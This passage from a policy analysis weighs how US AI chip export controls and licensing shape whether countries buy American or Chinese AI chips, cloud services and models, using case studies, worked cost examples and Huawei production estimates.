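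A team can retrain an open model on its own data, as Sunbird did, but OpenAI no longer lets new customers customise its hosted models. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computer scientist quoted by China Daily (2026), considers this control over the model the main advantage of Chinese open models over closed ones. Support also matters. *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Ahmet Akar, a former senior adviser at Amazon's cloud business, found that some American AI companies put applicants to their developer programmes through long reviews, while Chinese companies made the process easier.

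Fear of being cut off became more concrete on 12 June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company had to switch both off for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials lifted the order on 30 June but could reimpose it. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, responded to the shutdown by urging India to use smaller open models, including Chinese ones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*.

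Nobody can switch off a model that a company has already downloaded, but hosted Chinese models lack this protection. DeepSeek gave customers four days' notice before it began sending all V4-Pro requests to a different model. The June order doesn't fit the price-and-access view well, because customers who left Anthropic over it were reacting to an American restriction. But the order restricted models, so looser chip rules would not have prevented it.

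### Loans, contracts and equipment already in place

The argument about easy access also applies to data centres and networks. A Chinese supplier can build, equip and maintain a data centre under one contract and include a loan, while an American chipmaker sells one component and expects payment. A finance ministry might reasonably accept weaker hardware to spread the cost over many years. The Digital Silk Road, China's programme for digital infrastructure abroad, combines construction and financing in this way. In Africa, Huawei has pledged over $400 million for data centres and 5G laboratories, according to the Social Science Research Council.

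Owning Chinese equipment makes the next Chinese purchase easier. An operator with Huawei gear already has engineers who know it, spare parts and a sales contact. Kenya's mobile payment system M-Pesa runs on Huawei technology, and a Huawei-built data centre financed by a Chinese loan provides computing to the Kenyan government, as 张 reports. Chinese companies have been building African networks for more than 20 years, so American chip controls cannot have caused that head start.

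But a Chinese network doesn't commit its owner to a Chinese AI stack. A data centre with Huawei switches can house servers with Nvidia chips, and a customer on a Huawei phone network can open ChatGPT. John Tanui, the senior civil servant in Kenya's digital economy ministry, says African countries want to use both American and Chinese technology.

### When chip scarcity sets the price

Supporters of the exclusion view can reply that the chip rules may be part of the reason American AI is expensive. A shortage of chips raises the cost of renting local computing power, which makes the economical Chinese models that Harithas had in mind more attractive. A developer would then be truthful in saying she chose Qwen on price, even though American policy had contributed to the price difference.

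The cost of chips, borrowing and electricity is a likelier cause of Kenya's GPU shortage than American rules. The caps of 2025 never took effect, and the November 2026 rule does not name Kenya. Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) cites Michael Michie, who runs an AI company there. He says the limited supply of GPUs favours models that need less computing power, and that most of his clients choose Chinese ones, but he does not blame American rules for the shortage. The shortage also doesn't favour Chinese models in particular, because a small American model such as Gemma saves computing power too.

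Local scarcity also has little effect on the bills in the table above. A company in Kampala that buys tokens from Anthropic uses chips in someone else's data centre and pays the listed price. A licence requirement for Indonesia or Brazil does not raise that price, and could lower it slightly if chips meant for local buyers went to American cloud companies instead. Scarcity in China, however, does raise prices. DeepSeek said its August price increase was meant "to allocate resources more reasonably", and it charges most when demand is highest, which suggests that it is short of computing power. To the extent that American controls on China caused that shortage, they have made Chinese AI more expensive.

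The reply is strongest for a bank or ministry that must keep its data inside the country. It cannot use a model hosted abroad, so it depends on local chips. If refused or delayed licences made those chips scarce, it might settle for a small Chinese model, or for a Huawei system if Huawei had one to sell. Such buyers in the five countries named in the November 2026 rule could now be in this position. Even there, a buyer would need a reason not to rent from the exempt American cloud companies, such as a rule against foreign operators or a fear of another order like the one in June.

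## The view that conditional access keeps countries with American technology

Supporters of the leverage view argue that American chips are hard enough to replace that countries will accept conditions to keep buying them. They agree with Villasenor and Harithas that chip rules influence what countries buy, but they expect the opposite effect. A developer in Abu Dhabi who wants 50,000 Nvidia chips cannot easily find as many equally good ones elsewhere, so Washington can ask for tighter security or the removal of Huawei equipment and still keep the customer.

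Sam Winter-Levy made this argument for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, a month before the AI Diffusion Rule came out. He wrote that the United States could use foreign demand for its chips, data centres and models to court "swing states", as countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) became influential in AI. When the rule appeared, Carnegie's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) judged that it turned chip sales into a diplomatic tool. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* called the rule the most comprehensive American attempt so far to use dominance of the AI stack to regulate access to computing power.

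### The Carnegie proposal

On 8 May 2025, a week before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy published a detailed case for keeping tiers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), they separated three aims of chip policy: control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage in negotiations. They argued that each of the simpler policies under discussion would pursue one aim at the expense of the others.

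Restricting exports to all countries, including allies, would shut American cloud companies out of foreign markets. It might also lead Japan and the Netherlands to stop cooperating on controls against China. Lifting nearly all restrictions would let smuggling continue and leave Washington with little leverage. Negotiating separately with every country would overwhelm the officials who review licences, because four departments (Commerce, Defense, Energy and State) can each vote to refuse an application or add conditions.

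They preferred to keep the tiers and change the terms:

| Feature | AI Diffusion Rule | Carnegie proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured countries | 18 allies | Could add Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the EU, including Poland |
| Moving up a tier | Not mentioned | Open to negotiation |
| Orders without a licence, middle tier | About 1,700 H100s per company per year | About 300, doubling each year for three years |
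| India's allowance, 2025–27 | 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with a government deal | Higher, and higher again with a deal |
| American cloud companies with universal status | At most 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country | No limit for single countries, only overall ones |

Most of these changes loosen the rule, but the proposal tightens the allowance for small orders. A buyer could have abused that allowance by setting up shell companies and claiming it for each one. Ten shell companies could have imported 17,000 H100s a year without a licence under the 2025 rule, compared with 3,000 under the proposal.

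The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, shares the concern about shell companies. Its *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025) argues that American officials mostly punish violations afterwards and should instead block known smuggling methods in advance. Diversion is the main reason for controlling sales to countries that are not adversaries. But CNAS was asking for better enforcement, which does not require ranking countries.

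Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy explain why a ranking might still be necessary. Washington imposed controls on the Gulf and Central Asia in 2023, partly because of diversion, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. They expected restrictions on Southeast Asia to move the smuggling again, "perhaps to India, elsewhere in Asia, or Latin America". The November 2026 rule fits that forecast because it covers Brazil as well as four Southeast Asian countries, but being listed does not prove that smugglers had moved to a country.

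### How much a buyer will accept

Leverage depends on how much worse off the buyer would be with its best alternative. Suppose a data-centre operator expects to make $100 million from American chips, after paying for them, and $60 million from the next best option. It will accept conditions that cost it up to $40 million, whether the cost comes from audits, replacing equipment or turning away Chinese customers. If the alternative improves to $85 million, the limit falls to $15 million, even though the American chips are as good as before.

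An operator that rejects Washington's conditions might rent from an American cloud company, make do with older Nvidia chips or buy smuggled ones instead of turning to a Chinese supplier. If buying chips is worth $100 million to the operator and renting from an American company is worth $80 million, it will accept conditions that cost it up to $20 million. If the conditions cost more, it will rent, but Washington loses little because the operator is still using American technology. The United States loses the customer to China only if a Chinese supplier offers the best alternative, which depends on the quality and supply of Huawei's Ascend chips.

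American leverage is therefore strongest for chips and weakest for models, because anyone can download Qwen or DeepSeek without American permission. A later Carnegie Endowment study (2025) recommended that the US government focus its support on cloud services and models in a few large markets, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya. For these products, American companies have to win customers by offering something better.

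Washington can also make the alternatives worse. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened controls on advanced chips that foreign factories make for outside designers. Designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips now have fewer ways to show that their products fall outside the controls. A Brazilian or Malaysian company that designed its own chip to avoid American conditions would find it harder to have the chip made.

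A government has the most to gain from agreeing to conditions before the chips arrive. Once they are running, Washington cannot easily take them back, though it can threaten to withhold support for them or sales of the next generation. Newer chips soon outperform old ones, so a buyer that wants to stay competitive has to return every few years, which gives Washington another chance to bargain.

Officials can misjudge how much to ask for in exchange for chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned against trading advanced chips for minor concessions, such as larger purchases of American soybeans. They also warned that a country may care less about AI than Silicon Valley expects. If Washington asks such a country for too much, it could lose the sale to China, as the exclusion view predicts.

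### The Gulf agreements

The UAE and Saudi Arabia are a good test of the exclusion view, which suggests that they should have been among the first to turn to China because both came under licence requirements for advanced AI chips in 2023. Instead, G42, the UAE's leading AI company, began phasing out Chinese hardware in late 2023, and its investment arm sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. American officials spent months helping to broker that partnership, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, but failed to reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government.

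The Trump administration made much larger promises. During the president's visit in May 2025, the two governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Harithas treats 13,200 GB300s as equal to 50,000 H100s. At that rate, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, more than twice the abandoned country cap.

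These were permissions to buy. On the same day, the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* announced $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia, but that total does not show how many chips the country will receive, or when. There is better evidence of installed chips in the UAE. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s there. The A100 has slightly under a third of the H100's TPP, so this equals roughly 6,800 H100s. These chips were in Microsoft's own data centres, so the figure does not show how many Emirati companies had received.

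In July 2026 the United States went further and let the Emirati government and approved companies import advanced chips without a licence. The exempt companies include G42, its cloud business Core42 and American firms operating in the country (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). Ata, in *Major US boost for UAE*, reports that the UAE was the first Arab state to enter A:5, one of the trusted groups that the 2023 chip rules exempted. The UAE had therefore moved from restricted to favoured status, which the Carnegie proposal was meant to make possible.

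The UAE's cooperation on AI may not have been the main reason for the decision. The official notice cited decades of work against Iran and its allies, help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and Emirati trade and investment. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026) describes the decision as a reward for that help, and adds that the country's flagship AI firm plans to become an American company. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had wanted Washington to demand that Gulf states stop investing in China's AI and chip industries. The reasons Freifeld reports include no such promise.

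The Iran conflict could still affect how many chips arrive. In October 2026 Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company's AI plans for the region had not changed despite the conflict (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Berry was describing what the seller intends, which may differ from what it delivers.

The G42 case is good evidence that a company will give up Chinese suppliers for American chips, but weaker evidence about what Brazil or Malaysia would do. The Gulf states have cheap energy and enough money to buy chips in very large numbers, and they rely on the United States for military protection. A government without those resources or that military dependence may have less reason to accept American terms.

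### The American AI Exports Program

Washington has also tried to make American AI easier to buy. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, which aims to have companies form consortia that offer foreign customers every layer of the AI stack in one package. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited consortia to apply for official designation, after which American diplomats would present their packages abroad.

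The program is partly a response to Chinese competition. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes how Alibaba and Huawei market "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud services and ready-trained models for customers with little technical experience. If an American company sells such a customer only chips or only models, the customer has to put the rest together.

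Delays and confusion marred the early stages of the American AI exports program, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026), and companies could not submit proposals until April 2026. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) confirmed that the government had received 78 applications by July. That was three times as many as officials had expected, and some of them warned that the Commerce and State departments lacked the staff for their growing commercial work, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

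On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department designated the first 33 consortia. Their packages get diplomatic support, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Salesforce's package, for example, combines its cloud platform with AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal, without offering the full stack.

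A designation lets a consortium market its package with government backing, but the consortium still has to find a buyer. The first project officials promoted under the program was an AI data centre in South Korea, according to Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026). South Korea is a close ally whose companies already buy from American suppliers, and the deal might well have happened without federal help. The first designations are less than a month old, so it is too early to expect many contracts with non-aligned states.

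Winter-Levy and Tawil also criticised the program for naming no priority countries. They wanted officials to ask what was blocking a sale and whether government help would remove the obstacle. The deals that most need support are often risky, and China competes hardest in the countries that most want to deal with both sides. A program judged by total sales could therefore succeed in South Korea while doing little to influence Indonesia.

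Faster licence reviews matter more now that five more countries need licences. A consortium selling to a Brazilian-owned data centre can offer a quicker licence decision than the buyer would get in the ordinary queue, but the buyer is still worse off than before 19 November.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. Members sign a non-binding declaration. The founders were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, and by early December 2026 the group had 26 countries and the European Union:

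- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, India, Japan, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
- **Middle East:** Israel, Qatar and the UAE
- **Europe:** Britain, Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands (which takes part without having signed), Norway, Portugal and Sweden
- **The Americas:** Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay and the United States

The group has produced more agreements than deliveries. In August 2026 the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). In November ten countries signed a further declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration sets up five working groups and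 imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

Membership in Pax Silica does not guarantee access to chips. *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025) described the founders as Washington's most trusted partners in AI. Eleven months later, Singapore was among the five countries facing the new licence requirement. Saudi Arabia is not a member, but its leading AI company has permission to buy tens of thousands of chips.

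Joining Pax Silica does not require a country to break with China either. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a rival group that China proposed. Pax Silica may still help governments coordinate their policies on minerals and factories, but it is a weak test of leverage because members have given up little and the United States has promised them few chips in return.

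### Resentment, hedging and broken promises

Conditions can cause resentment even when a buyer accepts them. *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cites the damage to American diplomacy as one reason the 2025 framework was a bad idea. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that packages with visible US government backing also give supporters of sovereign AI something to campaign against. France hosted a national health database on Microsoft's cloud, but switched to a French provider after years of argument about possible American access to the data. Chip controls had nothing to do with the switch. The Carnegie proposal tries to limit resentment by giving countries a way to move up.

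American leverage may also weaken as it is used. A buyer that has feared losing its supply has a reason to invest in an alternative, and as the alternative improves, Washington can demand less. Harithas warned in his report for CSIS that the 2025 rule might create the rival AI stack it was supposed to prevent. But building one takes years, and many governments prefer to keep their options open. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a comparison of South Korea, Singapore and India, describes delay, hedging and selective alignment as ways such countries gain influence over AI governance. A country taking this approach would accept American chips on reasonable terms but avoid exclusive commitments.

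The most serious difficulty is that American policy keeps changing. In the example above, suppose the operator sees a 20% chance that Washington will cut off support early, which would reduce the value of the American chips from $100 million to $20 million. The chips' expected value is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = $84 million. Since the safe alternative is worth $60 million, the operator will accept conditions that cost it up to $24 million, down from $40 million, so Washington loses leverage even if Chinese chips do not improve.

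Malaysia had reason to think that risk had grown. From 14 July 2025, its government required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or ship them through the country, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *U.S. AI Chip Policy*. The Trump administration was reportedly drafting controls on Malaysia and Thailand at the time, so the permit is good evidence that the prospect of restrictions can change a government's behaviour. India also told exporters of sensitive goods to strengthen their compliance programmes. Sixteen months later, Washington imposed its licence requirement on Malaysia but not on India.

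BIS may have decided that the permit had not stopped enough smuggling, but other governments cannot easily tell what Malaysia should have done to avoid the requirement. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy advised Washington to say that countries could earn better access but not exactly how, to keep room to bargain. That vagueness also works against Washington, because governments have less reason to make reforms when they cannot tell which ones will be enough.

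## What each view predicts and how to test it

If a Malaysian data-centre company ordered Huawei's Ascend chips, supporters of all three views could explain the order. Some would cite the new licence requirement, others Huawei's price, and others excessive demands by American officials. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the company would have bought without the requirement. Nobody can observe that, so the closest substitute is what a similar company bought in a country where BIS did not impose the requirement.

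### Where the predictions differ

| Question | Exclusion view | Price-and-access view | Leverage view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do restricted countries turn to China more than similar unrestricted ones? | Yes | No | No, and perhaps less |
| When do they turn? | After a restriction, or a credible warning of one | After a new Chinese model, price cut or loan offer | Only if Washington asks for too much |
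| In which layer? | Chips and cloud, then models that need few chips | Mostly models, plus equipment bought on credit | Perhaps models, but not chips |
| What happens when access returns? | Chinese orders fall if the cause was shortage, but may continue if it was resentment or lock-in | Little changes | The country gives up Chinese hardware in exchange |

The most informative test is to compare restricted countries with similar unrestricted ones, because only the exclusion view predicts a larger turn to China in the restricted group. Restoring access is a less informative test, because a country that keeps buying from China afterwards could be locked in by the earlier restriction or could be getting a good price.

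The comparison is difficult because BIS did not pick countries at random. It put five of them on the November 2026 list because of diversion risk, which is likely to be higher where Chinese companies already use local data centres. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) suggests that the most likely reason for Brazil's listing is a project at the port of Pecém linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. If so, Chinese business led to the restriction, and a survey in 2027 could find more Chinese AI in the listed countries even if the licences had no effect.

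Economists often handle this problem with a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes rather than levels. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese suppliers' share of new AI computing rose from 10% to 25% in the restricted countries and from 5% to 17% in the others. The share rose 15 percentage points in the restricted countries, but 12 of those points might have come without the restrictions, so the restrictions may have caused the other 3. The method assumes that the share would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, so it works best when the two groups were moving in parallel beforehand.

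The test also has to treat chips and models separately. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Model use after June 2026 is especially hard to interpret because, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), that month's American order to Anthropic covered foreigners everywhere. Germans lost access along with Malaysians, which left no unrestricted foreign country for comparison.

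### Why the order of events misleads

The 2025 caps never took effect, so they could have influenced buyers only because buyers expected or resented them. Either effect would be hard to detect because a popular Chinese model came out within days of the rule.

On 20 January 2025, five days after BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, DeepSeek (2025) released R1, an open reasoning model that it described as equal to OpenAI's o1, along with six smaller versions that needed less computing power. DeepSeek almost certainly did not build these models in response to the rule, but monthly data on Chinese model use cannot separate the two events by timing alone. A Brazilian developer who adopted R1 in February 2025 did so after the rule, but so did developers in the United States, where the rule's caps did not apply. A rise in Brazil therefore supports the exclusion view only to the extent that it exceeded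 the rise in comparable countries outside the middle tier.

Buyers can also react before a restriction starts. If a company that normally buys 1,000 chips a month hears that a licence requirement is coming, it may buy 3,000 in the last month before it starts and none in the next two. Its demand hasn't changed, but a before-and-after comparison would show a collapse in American sales. BIS issued the November 2026 rule only three days before it took effect (The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026)). But Malaysian companies had been hearing about possible controls since the summer of 2025, and some may have ordered early.

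Long delivery times cause the opposite error, because a purchase may enter the statistics years after the buyer decides to make it. For example, the American share of satellite manufacturing fell after the controls of 1999, but Hoffner notes in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020) that the industry records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. The high share of the late 1990s therefore came partly from satellites ordered under earlier controls of the same kind. The share was recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the same controls were still in force. In 2011, though, industry analysts quoted in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* doubted that all the lost buyers would return.

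Public statements are another weak source of evidence. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that in September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei chips for a $494 million sovereign AI project. A government may announce such interest because it intends to buy the chips or because it wants Washington to offer better terms on Nvidia's, and the announcement would look the same either way. A signed contract is better evidence, and delivered chips are better still.

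Buyers also have a reason to keep real purchases quiet. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) interprets the BIS warning of May 2025 as barring anyone, American or foreign, from using or selling three of Huawei's Ascend chips. If few countries have bought Ascend chips since then, fear of American penalties may be part of the reason. Low sales would then be poor evidence that buyers are happy with American terms or think Huawei's chips are inadequate.

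### A buyer's choice, with invented numbers

A calculation shows when a licence requirement could change a purchase. Suppose a company in São Paulo wants a cluster of AI chips that newer hardware will make uncompetitive by a fixed date 48 months away. The company can apply for American chips or buy Chinese ones immediately. All the figures are invented.

| | American cluster | Chinese cluster |
|---|---|---|
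| Price | $100 million | $70 million |
| Performance | 100% | 70% |
| Monthly income after running costs | $5 million | $3.5 million |
| Wait | *w* months | None |
| Chance of refusal | *p* | None |

With no wait and no risk of refusal, the American cluster is worth 48 × 5 − 100 = $140 million to the company. The Chinese one is worth 48 × 3.5 − 70 = $98 million. The company prefers the American cluster by $42 million, although it costs more.

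Each month of waiting costs the company $5 million in income. If approval is certain, the Chinese offer is the better deal once the wait exceeds 42 ÷ 5 = 8.4 months.

The application may also be refused, with probability *p*. If the company pays only on delivery, and buys the Chinese cluster after a refusal that comes *w* months later, applying is worth an average of (1 − *p*)(140 − 5*w*) + *p*(98 − 3.5*w*) million dollars. The company is indifferent when this equals $98 million, which happens at *p* = (42 − 5*w*) ÷ (42 − 1.5*w*).

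| Wait for a decision and delivery | Chance of refusal above which the Chinese offer wins |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 82% |
| 4 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 36% |
| 8 months | 7% |

Whether the company applies depends heavily on how long it must wait for an answer. If the wait is two months or less, it will apply even when it expects an 80% chance of refusal, because a failed application does it little harm. If the wait is eight months, even a small risk of refusal is enough to deter it.

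The result is sensitive to the quality of the Chinese chips. With approval certain, the longest acceptable wait would fall from 8.4 months to 3.6 if the chips reached 80% of American performance, and rise to 18 months at 50%. A Chinese discount of $20 million would cut it from 8.4 months to 4.4. If the company instead counted the risk of American penalties for using Ascend chips as a $20 million cost, it would wait up to 12.4 months.

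The three views are different guesses about these inputs. In the price-and-access view, many buyers would choose the Chinese offer even if there were no wait for American chips, which in this example requires a Chinese price below $28 million. Open models come much closer to meeting that condition than chips do, since the weights are free. In the leverage view, the American performance advantage is large enough to outweigh any likely delay. The exclusion view holds only if some buyers would have bought American chips without the licence requirement but buy Chinese ones because of it.

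It also requires buyers who cannot or will not rent from an American cloud provider. If renting immediately were worth $110 million to the company, it would wait at most six months, rather than 8.4, for an approval it was sure to get, and it would never choose the Chinese offer, which is worth $98 million.

### What happened under other export controls

The closest precedent for moving a buyer down a tier is a Japanese restriction on South Korea. In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each contract to sell South Korea three chemicals used in chipmaking. Exporters had previously used bulk licences. Japan said South Korea had not done enough to prevent resale of strategic goods, though the dispute was reportedly also about wartime labour. *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) uses a difference-in-differences design to compare Japan's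 sales of the chemicals to South Korea with its sales to other countries and its sales of other products, using monthly data from January 2017 to May 2021.

Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use to etch and clean wafers, fell by 87.9% in value, and in 2021 they were still far below their earlier level. South Korean imports of the chemical rose by 281.5% from the United States and 144.2% from Taiwan, but by only an estimated 7% or so from China.

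Those percentages start from very different amounts, however. In 2018 South Korea bought about $145 million of hydrogen fluoride from China, $73 million from Japan, $9 million from Taiwan and $0.6 million from the United States. The estimates work out to roughly an extra $13 million from Taiwan, $10 million from China and less than $2 million from the United States, which together replace well under half of the $64 million lost from Japan. Makioka and Zhang think domestic production, which the government subsidised, filled part of the gap. Some of the American supply may also have come from Japan, because Japanese exports of the chemical to the United States nearly doubled.

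This is evidence that a licence requirement can drive buyers away for years, as the exclusion view predicts. But the buyers did not turn mainly to China, even though it was already their largest supplier, and their purchases from China did not jump when the controls began. South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China changed more sharply, rising by about 506%. Makioka and Zhang suggest that Korean chipmakers with factories in China may have moved production there to secure their chemicals. China's drive to build its own chip industry could also explain some of the increase.

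By contrast, South Korea's imports of Japanese photoresist, which chipmakers use to print circuit patterns, recovered quickly after a rush of buying in July 2019. Japan supplied almost 88% of South Korea's photoresist imports. It had restricted only the most advanced grades, and in December it allowed three-year bulk licences for some sales. Samsung also began buying from a Belgian joint venture part-owned by the Japanese producer JSR. This gave it another route to Japanese technology, much as a Brazilian company might rent Nvidia chips from an exempt American cloud provider. However, the customs category covered both restricted and unrestricted grades, so the trade data could hide a fall in the restricted ones. Data that combine AI chips with ordinary processors have the same weakness.

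Most research on American chip controls covers sellers to China rather than buyers elsewhere. A VoxEU column examines 17 Japanese companies that were major suppliers to Huawei. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 to compare products under American controls with uncontrolled products. It finds that the controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21%. Exports of chipmaking equipment to China from other economies rose by 66.2% on average, or about $11.45 billion a year. European exports more than doubled, while Taiwan's fell.

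China could replace American equipment because European and Japanese companies made good alternatives. Other economies' chip exports to China also rose at first, but after about eight months the effect turned negative. The rise in equipment exports also took about eight months to become clear. If buyers in Brazil and Southeast Asia respond at a similar pace, the effects of the November 2026 rule will not be visible in trade data before mid-2027.

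Armed drones provide better evidence for the exclusion view, because the refused buyers were third countries. Under a 1987 missile-control agreement, the United States sold very few. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, an essay by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann republished by Al Majalla, counts 18 countries that obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019. Eleven bought from China, and only France bought from the United States. The Washington Institute, a think tank, lists Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Iraq among the American partners with Chinese drones. It reports that many buyers in the region had looked elsewhere after the United States repeatedly refused them.

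Washington relaxed its interpretation of the agreement in July 2020, but American sales remained rare. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by the three main suppliers between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026) reports that 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021. Buyers had not returned to the United States, but not all of them had stayed with China. Turkey delivered quickly, and its drones had done well in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

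Timing also matters, because American refusals sent drone buyers to China only once China had drones to sell, more than twenty years after American restraint began. In *Who's prone to drone?*, Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022) analysed drone acquisitions from 1994 to 2019 and found that non-democracies became more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones only after 2010. They attribute the change to China's entry into the export market.

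## Whether China can supply AI chips and cloud computing abroad

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company, so it mostly determines whether countries short of American AI chips can turn to China, as the drone buyers did.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and should produce about 5.9 million in 2026. The gap in computing power is much wider because Nvidia's chips are faster. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to about 23 million. Even under the estimates most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

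Epoch AI based its 2026 estimate on how much memory Huawei can obtain. Most leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Since December 2024, American controls have cut China off from the best HBM, which South Korean and American companies make. Chinese manufacturers have only recently begun to make HBM in quantity.

| Chip | Estimated 2026 output | Source of memory |
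|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI inferred them from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls the result speculative. But Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. The 2025 figure is also close to the research firm SemiAnalysis's projection of 805,000, which The Decoder reported in *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

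Some reports count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, instead of whole chips, which makes Huawei's output look larger. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Huawei's 910C chip contains two dies, so 1.6 million would have been enough for about 800,000 chips.

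Huawei has also depended on foreign factories for the dies themselves. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by getting around export controls. As that stock runs out, Huawei relies on SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and concluded that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck. However, SMIC gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC. Turning a wafer into a finished Ascend also takes about eight months, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If Huawei had started extra wafers when the November 2026 rule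 took effect, the chips would be ready in July 2027.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its 2028 output would equal about 1 million H100s, or 1% of Nvidia's. Chips with slower memory or smuggled HBM would add to that. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, enough to supply many foreign buyers. Any advantage Washington gets from the shortage of Chinese chips may therefore last only a few years.

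### How much Chinese buyers leave for export

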